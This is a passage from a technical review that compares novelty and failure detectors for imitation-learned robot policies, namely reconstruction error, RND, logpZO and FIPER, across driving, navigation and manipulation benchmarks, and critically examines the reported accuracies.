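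For a patch with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a mean squared error of 0.01, as does adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on average. Without its constants, SSIM is 0.98 for the brighter patch and about 0.67 for the noisy one. SSIM is therefore sensitive to lost structure and, like Pomerleau's correlation, much less sensitive to brightness.

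Chen and colleagues trained their autoencoder on saliency maps from the Udacity dataset, which has over 45,000 images from real driving in California. They tested it on 500 held-out Udacity images and 500 images from a model car on an indoor track. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the Udacity images and almost 0 for the indoor ones, and the detector flagged every indoor image. Squared error on saliency maps separated the two groups less clearly, and squared error on the original images was worse still.

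Telling a street from an indoor track was an easy test because the two differ in almost every respect. Telling noisy Udacity images from the originals was harder. Squared error could not separate them, while SSIM did, though by less than it separated the two datasets. Chen and colleagues say that they don't try to determine whether the steering output is correct.

Using saliency maps also makes the detector depend on the network it monitors. If the steering network does not respond to a pedestrian, the pedestrian may not appear in the saliency map, leaving the autoencoder with nothing unfamiliar to reconstruct.

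### When steering gets worse but the error does not rise

In 2020, the same researchers, Chen, Yoon and Shao, took up steering errors in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*. They used three datasets: Udacity images, images from their indoor track, and driving data from the company Comma.ai. They trained on each dataset and tested on the other two, which gave 30 results across five detectors. In 28 of them, the detector flagged either every novel image or none. The other two detection rates were 39% and 5%.

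These all-or-nothing results suggest that a detector either picks up some general difference between two datasets or misses it completely. They provide little evidence of whether it could identify one dangerous moment within a drive.

A plain autoencoder trained on Udacity streets failed to detect the indoor track as novel, because its reconstruction error was lower there than on its training images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the indoor scenes being much plainer. Yoon and colleagues saw the same effect with blank grey images, whereas these images came from a moving camera.

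Chen and colleagues also made Udacity images gradually brighter, as strong sunlight might. The steering prediction moved further and further from its value on the original image, but the reconstruction errors of the autoencoders and VAEs did not reflect the change. This test gives better evidence about cause than Pomerleau's drive because the researchers changed only the brightness, not the road. It shows that steering error can rise without a matching rise in reconstruction error.

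An adversarial attack produced a more extreme case by changing every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that most increases the network's loss. In one example, with ε = 0.001, the predicted steering angle changed from 0 to 26 degrees. For a 60 × 160 greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the squared changes add up to less than 0.01, far too little to noticeably affect a pixel-based score. Ordinary cameras don't produce such changes by accident, but the example shows that the size of an image change can be a poor guide to the size of the resulting error.

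Chen and colleagues replaced reconstruction with a second network, trained to predict the absolute steering error from the saliency map and ten internal values of the steering network. For an imitation-learned policy, this error can be measured against the demonstrated actions, so training requires no recorded failures. Errors on the training images may be too small to learn from, so Chen and colleagues added adversarial images that caused large errors.

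The new score rose with both attack strength and image brightness. The brightness test is stronger evidence because the detector had trained on attacks of the same kind but not on brightened images. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for other types of novelty.

### Comparing meanings instead of pixels

Rausch and colleagues wanted a detector that responds to differences in meaning between similar images. In their driving example, two images of pedestrians near a zebra crossing may look almost the same, although the vehicle must stop in one case and can continue in the other. However, they tested the detector on handwritten digits and letters, not on driving.

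The first experiment was Richter and Roy's test, in which an autoencoder trained on digits had to recognise letters as novel, and it succeeded. The digits 2, 3 and 5 were then left out of the training data and used as a second novel category. The same kind of autoencoder missed 83% of these unknown digits, which look much more like the training images than letters do.

A narrower bottleneck helped. Rausch and colleagues proposed that the bottleneck for n known classes should have between log₂ n (rounded up) and n numbers, which gives three to seven for seven known digits. A seven-number bottleneck and a deeper network reduced the share of missed digits to 8%, with false alarms on 8% of known digits.

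They then replaced pixel error with a semantic error. A classifier labels both the original image and the autoencoder's copy, and the detector raises an alarm if the labels differ. It detected all 100 unknown digits and all 100 letters, but the false alarm rate rose to 20%.

With 100 test images and no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. Rausch and colleagues also used novel examples to choose the network layout. The method raises no alarm if the classifier gives the original and the copy the same wrong label.

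For an imitation-learned policy, the natural equivalent would be to run it on both the camera image and its reconstruction, then compare the actions. A change in the clouds would then matter only if it changed the steering. A generative policy would need the same random noise for both runs, since otherwise the actions could differ by chance. Blurred reconstructions might still cause false alarms during delicate movements, where small visual details affect the action.

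### Reconstruction error in path planning

In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) combined reconstruction error with a classifier's confidence. A simulated vehicle drove across a lunar landscape, using a network to classify the terrain and a planner to choose the path. The policy was not learned from demonstrations. During testing, the vehicle encountered astronauts and human-made obstacles that were absent from the training images.

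Their competency score estimates the probability that the classifier is right. It multiplies the classifier's confidence in its chosen class by an estimate of the probability that the image is in-distribution. If ℓ is the reconstruction error, and errors on held-out images of a class have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the second factor for that class is

1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ)/σ − z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and z sets the tolerance. The full score averages this factor over the classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

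For μ = 10, σ = 2 and z = 2, the factor has these values:

| Reconstruction error ℓ | Estimated probability of being in-distribution |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.02 |

An error of 20 is five standard deviations above the mean but barely lowers the score, so the choice of z matters a great deal. The factor also never falls when the reconstruction error is low, so an unfamiliar object that the autoencoder reconstructs well gets a high rating.

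In Pohland and Tomlin's tests, most images with unfamiliar objects had competency scores below 0.3, while correctly classified familiar images scored close to 1. The score separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly and outperformed twelve existing methods.

For path planning, they also scored individual regions. They divided the image into segments, removed one segment at a time and trained a network to fill the gap from the surrounding pixels. The score used the average error within the segment. Averaging keeps a large background from outweighing a small obstacle. The network never receives the missing segment, so it cannot copy an unfamiliar object. For example, a smooth white panel on grey soil might be easy for an autoencoder to reproduce but hard to guess from the soil around it.

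One of Pohland and Tomlin's planners samples possible paths and rejects any whose lowest regional competency score falls below a threshold. It then chooses the remaining path that makes the most progress. If no path remains, the vehicle backs up and turns away. They report far fewer collisions with unfamiliar obstacles than with a planner that ignored competency. They found the regional scores particularly useful for efficient navigation, since a score for the whole image does not indicate which way to turn.

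### From the copied image to the policy's internal code

Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, return to imitation-learned policies, but their own score is not a reconstruction error. They retrain a navigation policy with a VAE-style encoder, whose distribution over codes training pulls towards a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. For one entry of the code with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

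½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

and the score adds it up over all entries. An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 contributes 0, and one with μ = 3 and σ = 1 contributes 4.5. Training keeps the score low on demonstrations, but nothing forces it to be high elsewhere, so whether it detects novelty is an empirical question.

Wang and colleagues recorded 180 ten-second trajectories. Half were normal. In the other half, after eight seconds, the camera was blacked out, the path was blocked or a moving obstacle appeared at close range. The normal and anomalous labels describe the situation, not whether a policy steered wrongly. They compared InFeR with Richter and Roy's autoencoder, a VAE, RND and a density model. InFeR had the best detection results, particularly in a version whose policy remembers earlier images.

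In the same comparison, Wang and colleagues tested reconstruction error directly by training one VAE and computing two scores from it, the image's reconstruction error and the KL divergence of the code. The KL score detected failures better. Methods based on reconstruction missed some blocked paths where the obstruction had few visual features, and the VAE's reconstruction error also produced false alarms on fine texture. One would expect both mistakes from a score that adds up pixel errors.

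The researchers then tested InFeR on a four-legged Spot robot. A heatmap showed which part of the image had raised the score, and the robot turned away from that part or retraced its steps. If it could not recover, it asked for help. The table gives results for the policy with memory, based on 20 trials per situation. "Handled" means the robot detected the problem and either recovered or, where recovery was impossible, asked for help. The last column shows results for a version that chose recovery actions at random.

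| Situation | Detected | Handled with the heatmap | Handled with random recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera failure | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Obstruction with a nearby way out | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle at close range | 90% | 85% | 55% |

The two versions had equal detection rates, so the difference comes from knowing where the unfamiliar object is. Every trial contained a problem, so the table gives no false-alarm rate. In some recorded trajectories, the detector reacted to chairs and tables too early.

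InFeR also requires retraining the policy from scratch, whereas an engineer can add a separate autoencoder to a finished policy. On two tasks under familiar conditions, the original policy succeeded in 90% of trials on each, while the retrained policy succeeded in 90% and 80%.

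## Comparisons of scores on manipulation rollouts

Tests on robot arms usually treat each rollout as a single example. Researchers run a policy many times, label each rollout a success or a failure, and compute the novelty score at every step. They then take the highest score in each rollout and use AUC to measure how well it separates failures from successes.

Comparing scores on manipulation rollouts is closer to what a robot team needs than a test on images, because the labels record whether the robot completed its task. But failures often last longer than successes, which can distort the result. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, point out that LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run until time is up. A detector that only counted steps would then look perfect. A fluctuating score also benefits, because longer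 rollouts give it more chances to spike. If it has an independent 1% chance of a high spike at each step, it spikes at least once in 63% of rollouts with 100 steps and in 95% of those with 300. Gu and colleagues therefore score all rollouts of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

### Nine scores on six tasks

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores that need no failure data in their FAIL-Detect framework. They tested the scores on four simulated manipulation tasks from Robomimic: putting a square nut on its peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms, and assembling a frame from several parts. They also used a real two-armed robot, which folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill.

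The researchers also made each task harder. In simulation, they moved the camera up by 10 cm during the rollout, as if someone had bumped it. With a flow-matching policy, this lowered the success rate from 85% to 63% for the hammer and from 77% to 53% for the frame. On the real robot, a person pulled the red towel out of place after the first fold, or the towel started crumpled next to a blue spatula that appeared in no demonstration. In the spill task, the robot had to use the green towel. Each simulated task had 1,000 test rollouts under familiar conditions and 2,000 with the moved camera. The hardware tests had at most 50 rollouts per situation.

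RND received the observation and the action chunk together, a combination that is hard to score well, as Nikulin and colleagues found with their simulated walker. Three of the other scores matter most for the comparison:

- STAC samples 256 action chunks at every step and measures how much they disagree with the chunks from the previous step where the two overlap in time.
- PCA-kmeans compresses the observation features and measures the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the training data.
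- logpZO, which Xu and colleagues introduced, uses a flow-matching network that learns to turn observations into random noise.

None of the nine is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, although Xu and colleagues mention earlier work that used one on mobile robots. However, logpZO is more closely related to reconstruction than its name suggests. In training, its network f receives a blend O + s(Z − O) of an observation O and a noise vector Z, with s between 0 and 1, and learns to output Z − O. To score a new observation, the detector sets s = 0 and computes

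‖O + f(O, 0)‖².

Xu and colleagues interpret O + f(O, 0) as the noise that corresponds to O, which should be an unusually long vector if O is unfamiliar. But at s = 0 the input contains no information about Z. If training draws Z independently of O, the network's best output is −O, because the average noise is zero. The score is then the squared difference between O and the network's copy of it. The network has no bottleneck, but training at values of s slightly above 0 discourages it from copying every input, because there it has to treat small departures from the data as noise. So the results for logpZO suggest that some form of reconstruction can work on rollouts, but an ordinary autoencoder might do much worse.

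### Which scores came out ahead

Xu and colleagues ranked the scores by balanced accuracy and by weighted accuracy. This gave 16 rankings in simulation, from four tasks under two conditions, and 12 on hardware.

| Score | Simulation: top three | Simulation: best | Hardware: top three | Hardware: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 | 9 of 12 | 7 |
| RND | 10 of 16 | 2 | 8 of 12 | 0 |
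| STAC | 9 of 16 | 4 | not run | not run |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 of 16 | 0 | 7 of 12 | 1 |

For logpZO in simulation, the caption of the results figure gives nine wins and the text gives ten. A score ranked at random would reach the top three about five times in each column. RND did so clearly more often, though it usually didn't rank first.

The rankings are not fully independent, since both accuracy measures are calculated from the same TPR and TNR. It is also easy to get a high weighted accuracy when a policy rarely fails, because the TPR then gets most of the weight. On the can task under familiar conditions, a detector that flagged every rollout would have a weighted accuracy of 0.98 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Xu and colleagues report that logpZO stood out in weighted accuracy, while RND was better at keeping both TPR and TNR high. Counting wins therefore probably overstates the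 gap between the two methods for a team that cares about false alarms.

The detectors were far from reliable. The best-performing score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. A team that had to commit to one score should expect somewhat lower accuracy, because it wouldn't know in advance which score would be best in a given setting.

The hardware figures are also imprecise. With the green towel, the diffusion policy failed in about 24 of 50 rollouts. If a detector's true TPR is 75%, its measured TPR on 24 failures has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points.

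### How early the alarms came

In simulation, RND usually raised its alarm before a successful rollout would have ended, but it was among the three fastest scores in only three of eight settings and the fastest in one. logpZO was among the three fastest in seven settings and the fastest in three.

STAC was the slowest in nearly all settings, and its alarms came after the average successful rollout had finished. On the nut task, successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, and STAC's average alarm came at step 352. Much of that delay came from its threshold. The original version of STAC uses a constant threshold, but Xu and colleagues gave the other scores one that varies over time. When they gave STAC the same kind of threshold, its average alarm on the nut task moved to step 119 and its weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76. With the hammer and the moved camera, alarms also came earlier,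 but weighted accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.46. Part of RND's advantage over STAC in the main comparison may therefore come from the time-varying threshold.

The methods differ more clearly in computing time. STAC took 1.45 seconds per time step on a graphics card because it has to sample many action chunks, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds. RND should be similarly fast, since it needs only one pass through each of its two networks.

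### Familiar thresholds in unfamiliar conditions

Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful rollouts from the normal camera position, and the same thresholds still worked after the camera was moved.

When Xu and colleagues applied thresholds from familiar conditions to the crumpled towel or the green one on the real robot, most scores did worse. In some cases the TNR fell close to zero, meaning the detector flagged almost every rollout, including the successful ones. Such a detector would have been responding to the change in conditions without distinguishing the attempts that would fail. With the green towel, the diffusion policy still succeeded about half the time, so the detector would have stopped the robot in dozens of attempts that were going well.

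In partial defence, Xu and colleagues note that successful rollouts in the new conditions were often slow and jittery, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable if the robot's owner cares about smooth motion. But if the detector is meant to predict whether the towel ends up folded, an alarm on a jittery but successful rollout is still a false alarm.

Their remedy was to set a new threshold from successful rollouts in the new conditions. This helps only if the team knows about the change beforehand and can collect successful rollouts under it, which defeats much of the purpose of a novelty score. The samples were also small. For the crumpled towel, 13 rollouts determined how far above the average a score could rise before triggering an alarm. With so few, the lowest false-alarm rate that a conformal bound can guarantee is 1/14, or about 7%.

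The time-varying threshold may have added false alarms. Suppose the score always jumps from 1 to 3 when the gripper closes, which happens around step 45 in the calibration rollouts. The threshold might then be 4 around step 45 and 2 at other times. If a slower rollout reaches the same grasp at step 70, its score of 3 triggers an alarm even though the grasp is fine. Xu and colleagues observed such slow successes on the real robot.

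### When the score follows the gripper

The learned scores sometimes relied on the state of the gripper instead of the images. This matters because it affects what kind of novelty the scores measured. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, but they don't say how often it happened or in which tasks.

The linear theory provides one possible explanation. In it, the expected RND score is proportional to a squared distance, so large changes in individual inputs count for more. A gripper reading that switches from −1 to 1 adds 4 to the squared distance, while 200 image features that each change by 0.1 add only 2 in total. A misplaced nut may change many features slightly, whereas a gripper changes one reading a lot.

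A score that relies on the gripper can still be useful. If the nut slips out, the fingers may close further than they do around a nut, and that finger gap is unfamiliar while the arm is moving towards the peg. Xu and colleagues found that logpZO rose abruptly when the gripper lost the nut, and they take such matches in timing as a sign that the score captures task-relevant events. But both the image and the finger gap can change at that moment, so the timing is not enough to identify which of them raised the score.

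When the robot releases the nut and it comes to rest at a tilt, the arm is in the usual place and the gripper is open, just as after a success, so only the image differs. A score that depended little on the image would miss this failure, however novel the tilted nut looked.

It also complicates the results with the green towel. A score that followed only the robot readings would not respond directly to the towel's colour, but it could respond to the slow, jittery motion that the new colour caused the policy to produce. The high scores of successful rollouts could therefore come from either the appearance of the towel or the movement of the arms. If they came from the movement, making the detector better at using images might increase false alarms, because it would then react to the colour too.

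A team could test whether an RND detector relies on images by training a second detector on robot readings alone. If the second separated successes from failures as well as the full detector, the images would be contributing little. The team could also take successful rollouts and replace the image features at each step with those from a different stage of the task, leaving the robot readings unchanged. If the full detector's score barely rose, it would not be using the images.

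### RND on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the box", and outputs actions. Because one VLA performs many tasks, it may be given a task it can do but that is new to the detector. Gu and colleagues argue that treating everything unfamiliar as a failure is therefore too restrictive for VLAs.

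Gu and colleagues tested an altered form of RND on the models' internal features. They trained one RND pair on successful rollouts and another on failed ones, and the score was the first pair's error minus the second's. Because this version uses failure data, it doesn't measure novelty alone. The table gives its AUC on tasks used to train the detectors and on held-out tasks. The last column shows SAFE-MLP, a small classifier they trained on the same successes and failures.

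| Model and test | RND, training tasks | RND, held-out tasks | SAFE-MLP, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.887 | 0.816 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.719 | 0.694 | 0.733 |
| π0, SimplerEnv (simulated) | 0.851 | 0.659 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 0.620 | 0.458 | about 0.64 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that RND and logpZO overfit to the training tasks. The two-pair design may partly explain this. On a new task, both pairs can have large errors because neither was trained on anything like it, and the difference between those errors may be mostly noise. The results also vary a lot with the choice of held-out tasks. For π0 on LIBERO, the standard deviation across three random splits was 19 percentage points.

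RND did best with π0-FAST on LIBERO, where the actions became unstable during failures and the arm often moved out of the camera's view. With OpenVLA, which usually failed by freezing or shaking in one place, RND scored close to chance. SAFE-MLP reached 0.735 on held-out tasks with OpenVLA, so the model's features contained information about failure that RND was not using.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested the usual form of RND, trained only on successes. They used the model π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which takes LIBERO's four groups of tasks and moves the objects, changes the surroundings, or alters the objects' appearance. For each group, RND trained on 50 successful rollouts from the original tasks, and another 50 set the threshold. Each of the 12 combinations had 500 test rollouts. These are the AUC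 values for RND:

| Task group | Objects moved | Surroundings changed | Appearance altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.815 | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| Goal | 0.859 | 0.832 | 0.732 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.542 |
| Object | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.630 |

The average was 0.736, and the average balanced accuracy was 0.630. RND's performance depended more on the group of tasks than on the kind of change, so a good result on one group is weak evidence of a good result on another. The rollouts behind the highest value included only 11 failures out of 500, a success rate of 97.8%.

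Scores based on the model's actions did better on average. Lee and Har's own method, which adds small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the resulting actions differ, had an average AUC of 0.866 and a balanced accuracy of 0.760. Sampling several action chunks and measuring their spread gave 0.814 and 0.712. The figures for every method in the comparison may be somewhat too high, because Lee and Har took the highest score over the whole rollout, and failed rollouts in LIBERO run longer than successful ones.

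Lee and Har suggest that successful rollouts may also depart from the training data, and their detection times support this. When the surroundings changed in the Object group, RND's alarms on failed rollouts came, on average, less than 4% of the way through. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the alarms must have been a response to the scene and not to a mistake. RND's balanced accuracy in this setting was 0.508, close to chance.

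The ranking reversed on a real robot. Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box, then ran it 50 times with a black cup. It succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times.

| Score | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm (% of rollout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.948 | 0.908 | 60 |
| Perturbed weights | 0.862 | 0.825 | 51 |
| Sampled actions | 0.803 | 0.800 | 48 |
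| PCA-kmeans | 0.822 | 0.733 | 51 |

With 30 successes and 20 failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.908 means that RND misjudged only four or five of the 50 rollouts. It left nearly all the successes unflagged, even though every rollout had the unfamiliar black cup and the threshold came from rollouts with the green one. This is the opposite of what happened with FAIL-Detect's towels. One possible reason is that Lee and Har applied RND to features from the last layer before the actions, which may contain little information about a colour that makes no difference to the grasp. Their own explanation is that novelty and failure go together more closely when the robot has only one task in a fairly constrained setting. RND was also the slowest to raise an alarm, so it may have been detecting failures that were already under way.

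*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) compares three novelty scores on the same last-layer features, using π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, on real manipulation tasks. A flow-matching policy generates each action from random noise, so its features normally vary with that noise. *VLA-FAIL* uses the same noise for every observation so that only a change in the observation can change the features.

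The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. RND scored 0.92 with X-VLA and 0.73 with π0.5, logpZO scored 0.90 and 0.76, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 and 0.72. A detector that guesses at random scores about the share of rollouts that fail, so the figures for the two models are not directly comparable. With the features held fixed, the choice of novelty score made little difference. That favours the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only means and covariances and no additional trained network.

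Seligmann and colleagues also tested a score that compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. On a long kitchen task with π0.5, this score reached 0.99, compared with 0.62 for the Mahalanobis distance. The action score worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. The Mahalanobis distance tended to be better when the policy kept repeating a failed action, because successive chunks then match. Neither reliably detects a robot that smoothly stops or ignores its instruction.

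### Reconstruction error on force and motion

None of the four studies that tested RND on rollouts included an autoencoder score. The closest evidence on reconstruction error comes from *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* by Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025). They trained VAEs to reconstruct short windows of sensor readings, which included the position and speed of the robot's tool and the forces on it, but no images. They recorded normal runs and runs with deliberately caused failures, and an operator marked when each anomaly began.

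| Task | Controller | Normal runs | Anomalous runs | AUC, by type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a cable | Diffusion policy | 20 | 50 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Driving a screw | Fixed positions | 140 | 40 | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| Polishing metal | Force control | 30 | 50 | 0.14 to 0.93 |

Only the cable task used an imitation-learned policy, and it has 70 labelled runs. The autoencoder was trained on the same demonstrations as the policy, so the detector required no extra data collection. It detected a person pushing the arm, a misaligned plug, a connector of the wrong size and a missing plug, each with an AUC of at least 0.98. For a misplaced workpiece, the AUC was 0.78, and it fell below 0.4 when the window was shorter than a second.

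These AUC values are calculated over windows of sensor data, not whole rollouts, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for RND. The failures were also staged, so the values show whether reconstruction error responds to a bent plug or a shove, but not whether it would detect the mistakes that a diffusion policy makes by itself.

In the polishing task, the AUC was 0.14 when the robot used the wrong sandpaper, which means that the abnormal windows usually had lower errors than the normal ones, as the blank grey images did in Yoon and colleagues' tests. Grambow and colleagues attribute the poor results in this task to the large variation in force during normal polishing, but that would explain an AUC near 0.5 rather than 0.14.

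Choosing a threshold was a problem even when the AUC was high. Grambow and colleagues set a separate threshold for each sensor at the largest error on held-out normal runs. When a person pushed the arm during the cable task, the AUC was 1.00, but the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) was only 0.54. A threshold chosen using failure data would have raised the F1 score to 0.99. In live tests, a slightly different starting position caused false alarms.

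More demonstrations did not always help. On the cable task, the AUC was 0.73 with two demonstrations, 0.85 with five and 0.86 with ten, then fell to 0.78 with 15 or 20. Grambow and colleagues suspect that the later demonstrations were more varied or of lower quality. Greater variety could also have taught the autoencoder to reconstruct more of the abnormal signals, but a single sequence of five training sets is too little evidence to tell. Training RND on the same windows would give the direct comparison that the other studies lack.

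## FIPER's use of random network distillation on policy embeddings

A detector that flags every unfamiliar scene will stop a robot in many attempts that would have succeeded, as happened with the green towel. FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime), Römer and colleagues' detector, tries to avoid this by combining RND with a second score, raising an alarm only when both the policy's embeddings look unfamiliar and its sampled actions are unusually scattered.

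### The RND score

FIPER freezes the policy's encoder and passes each embedding to RND's target and predictor networks. The target has four layers, the first three with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units. The predictor has the same first three layers, followed by layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units and an output layer, for a total of more than 20 million weights.

The nominal data are successful rollouts of the policy, not the demonstrations, so a team can add the detector to a policy whose training data it doesn't have. Römer and colleagues used 50 rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Ten rollouts can be very little data. In one real task, where a robot pushes a chair, the average rollout lasts only eight policy steps, and the policy generates one action chunk per step. Ten rollouts then give about 80 embeddings, and Römer and colleagues hold back a tenth for validation. The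 rest fits into a single training batch, so 250 passes over the data give only 250 weight updates.

Let s(t) be the distance between the two networks' outputs at policy step t. FIPER adds up the last w distances,

s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − w + 1),

and compares the sum with a threshold. Römer and colleagues' reason is that current policies often cope with one odd observation, whereas several in a row are likely to cause errors that compound.

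### The entropy condition

At every step, the policy also samples between 30 and 256 action chunks for the same observation. FIPER converts them into predicted positions of the robot's hand, divides the space into cells and counts the samples in each cell. If a share p_c of the samples for one future moment falls into cell c, the entropy for that moment is

−Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

and the action score is the sum over all the moments in the chunk.

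If all 32 samples fall into one cell, the entropy is 0 bits. If half go left around an obstacle and half go right, the entropy is 1 bit, however wide the obstacle is. If each sample falls into its own cell, the entropy is 5 bits. Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance because variance would also be large in the left-right case, even though the policy has two clear plans.

FIPER sums the entropy over a separate window and compares the sum with a separate threshold. Römer and colleagues require both sums to exceed their thresholds at the same step because a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and varied demonstrations can make its actions uncertain for a while even in a successful rollout.

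### Five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real-world tasks. They changed the conditions in some of the simulated test rollouts and all of the real-world ones.

| Task | Goal | Changed conditions | Test rollouts | Success rate, familiar | Success rate, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (simulated) | Push two blocks into boxes of the same colour | Block sizes, box positions | 400 | 89% | 57% |
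| Stacking (simulated) | Place a block in a target area | Block sizes, target position | 800 | 60% | 36% |
| PushT (simulated) | Push a T-shaped block into position | Size and proportions of the T | 300 | 40% | 29% |
| Pretzel (real) | Fold a rope into a pretzel | Position and twist of the rope | 20 | none run | 50% |
| PushChair (real) | Push a chair under a table | Starting position of the chair | 20 | none run | 67% |

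The next table gives the balanced accuracy on each task, followed by averages over the five tasks. "RND on actions" is a variant that scores the generated action chunks instead of the embeddings.

| | RND | RND on actions | logpZO | Entropy | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
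| Pretzel | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| PushChair | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average accuracy | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Average TPR | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average TNR | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average detection time | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Timestep-wise accuracy | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

FIPER has the highest average accuracy, but PCA-kmeans did better on the stacking task, with an accuracy of 0.75 and a detection time of 0.19, compared with 0.73 and 0.28 for FIPER. Römer and colleagues' own results therefore don't support the claim on their project page that FIPER predicts failures earlier and more accurately than the baselines in all five environments.

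RND and logpZO have similar accuracies, but RND raises more false alarms and logpZO misses more failures. RND caught 89% of failures and flagged 55% of successes, while logpZO caught 55% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. RND therefore suits a team that can tolerate frequent interruptions. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings may justify false alarms in surgical assistance but may not in warehouse work, because a person there has to check each alarm.

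### Timestep-wise accuracy

Timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), the version of balanced accuracy that Römer and colleagues discount for delay, combines these properties in one number. If DT is the average normalised detection time, then

TWA = ½ (TPR × (1 − DT) + TNR).

The formula treats a detector that flags a failed rollout at time t as correct only from t onwards. With RND's averages, it gives ½ (0.89 × 0.82 + 0.45) ≈ 0.59. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that flags every rollout at the first step.

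A detector can get a higher TWA by reacting to the scene before the robot has done anything. On the rope task, PCA-kmeans raised its alarms 1% of the way through, on average, and flagged 70% of the successes, yet its TWA was 0.64. RND raised its alarms 44% of the way through and had a TWA of 0.55, although its balanced accuracy was higher, at 0.72 against 0.65.

### The spread behind RND's averages

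On PushT, RND flagged 80% of the failures but also 69% of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.55. Its detection time was 0.02. The longest rollout has 38 policy steps, so the average alarm came within about one step of the start, when the policy had hardly moved the block.

These alarms make RND look faster than it is. Its TNR was below 0.4 on both PushT and the sorting task, so Römer and colleagues put its detection times for those tasks in brackets. Without them, RND's average detection time rises from 0.18 to 0.24, slightly slower than entropy's average of 0.21 on the same three remaining tasks.

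The rope task shows why some alarms have to come late. Twisting the rope about its own axis changes how it bends, but the first images look normal. The difference appears only after the robot puts one end down and the rope moves back.

On PushChair, RND's accuracy averaged 0.80 across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Its TNR averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The policy and test rollouts were the same for every seed, so this spread comes from the random weights and training of the RND networks. A team that trained the detector once might get one that rarely interrupts successful rollouts or one that interrupts most of them. The small training set and the variation between random targets that the theory predicts may both contribute to the spread. The standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from having only 20 test rollouts.

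### RND on actions

Römer and colleagues adapted the action variant from ReDiffuser, an earlier method that uses RND to choose the most reliable of several sampled plans. On average, this variant was less accurate than RND on embeddings, and it missed more than half of the failures. On the rope task, it detected only 13% of failures.

One likely reason is that a failing policy often produces ordinary actions. If the gripper closes just beside the rope and then lifts, the motion is familiar from successful runs, even though the rope stays on the table. The image shows the mistake, so the embedding can reflect it. But the action variant was slightly better on the sorting and chair tasks.

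### How much RND adds to entropy

Entropy alone averaged 0.74, and adding RND raised the average to 0.78. Almost none of this gain comes from the three simulated tasks, where FIPER's TPR and TNR over 1,500 total test rollouts are within three percentage points of those for entropy alone.

The chair task accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. On that task, both detectors caught every failure, and RND raised the TNR from 0.60 to 0.93. But only about 13 of the 20 test rollouts were successes, so the improvement amounts to about four rollouts, which is too little evidence to conclude that RND makes entropy more reliable.

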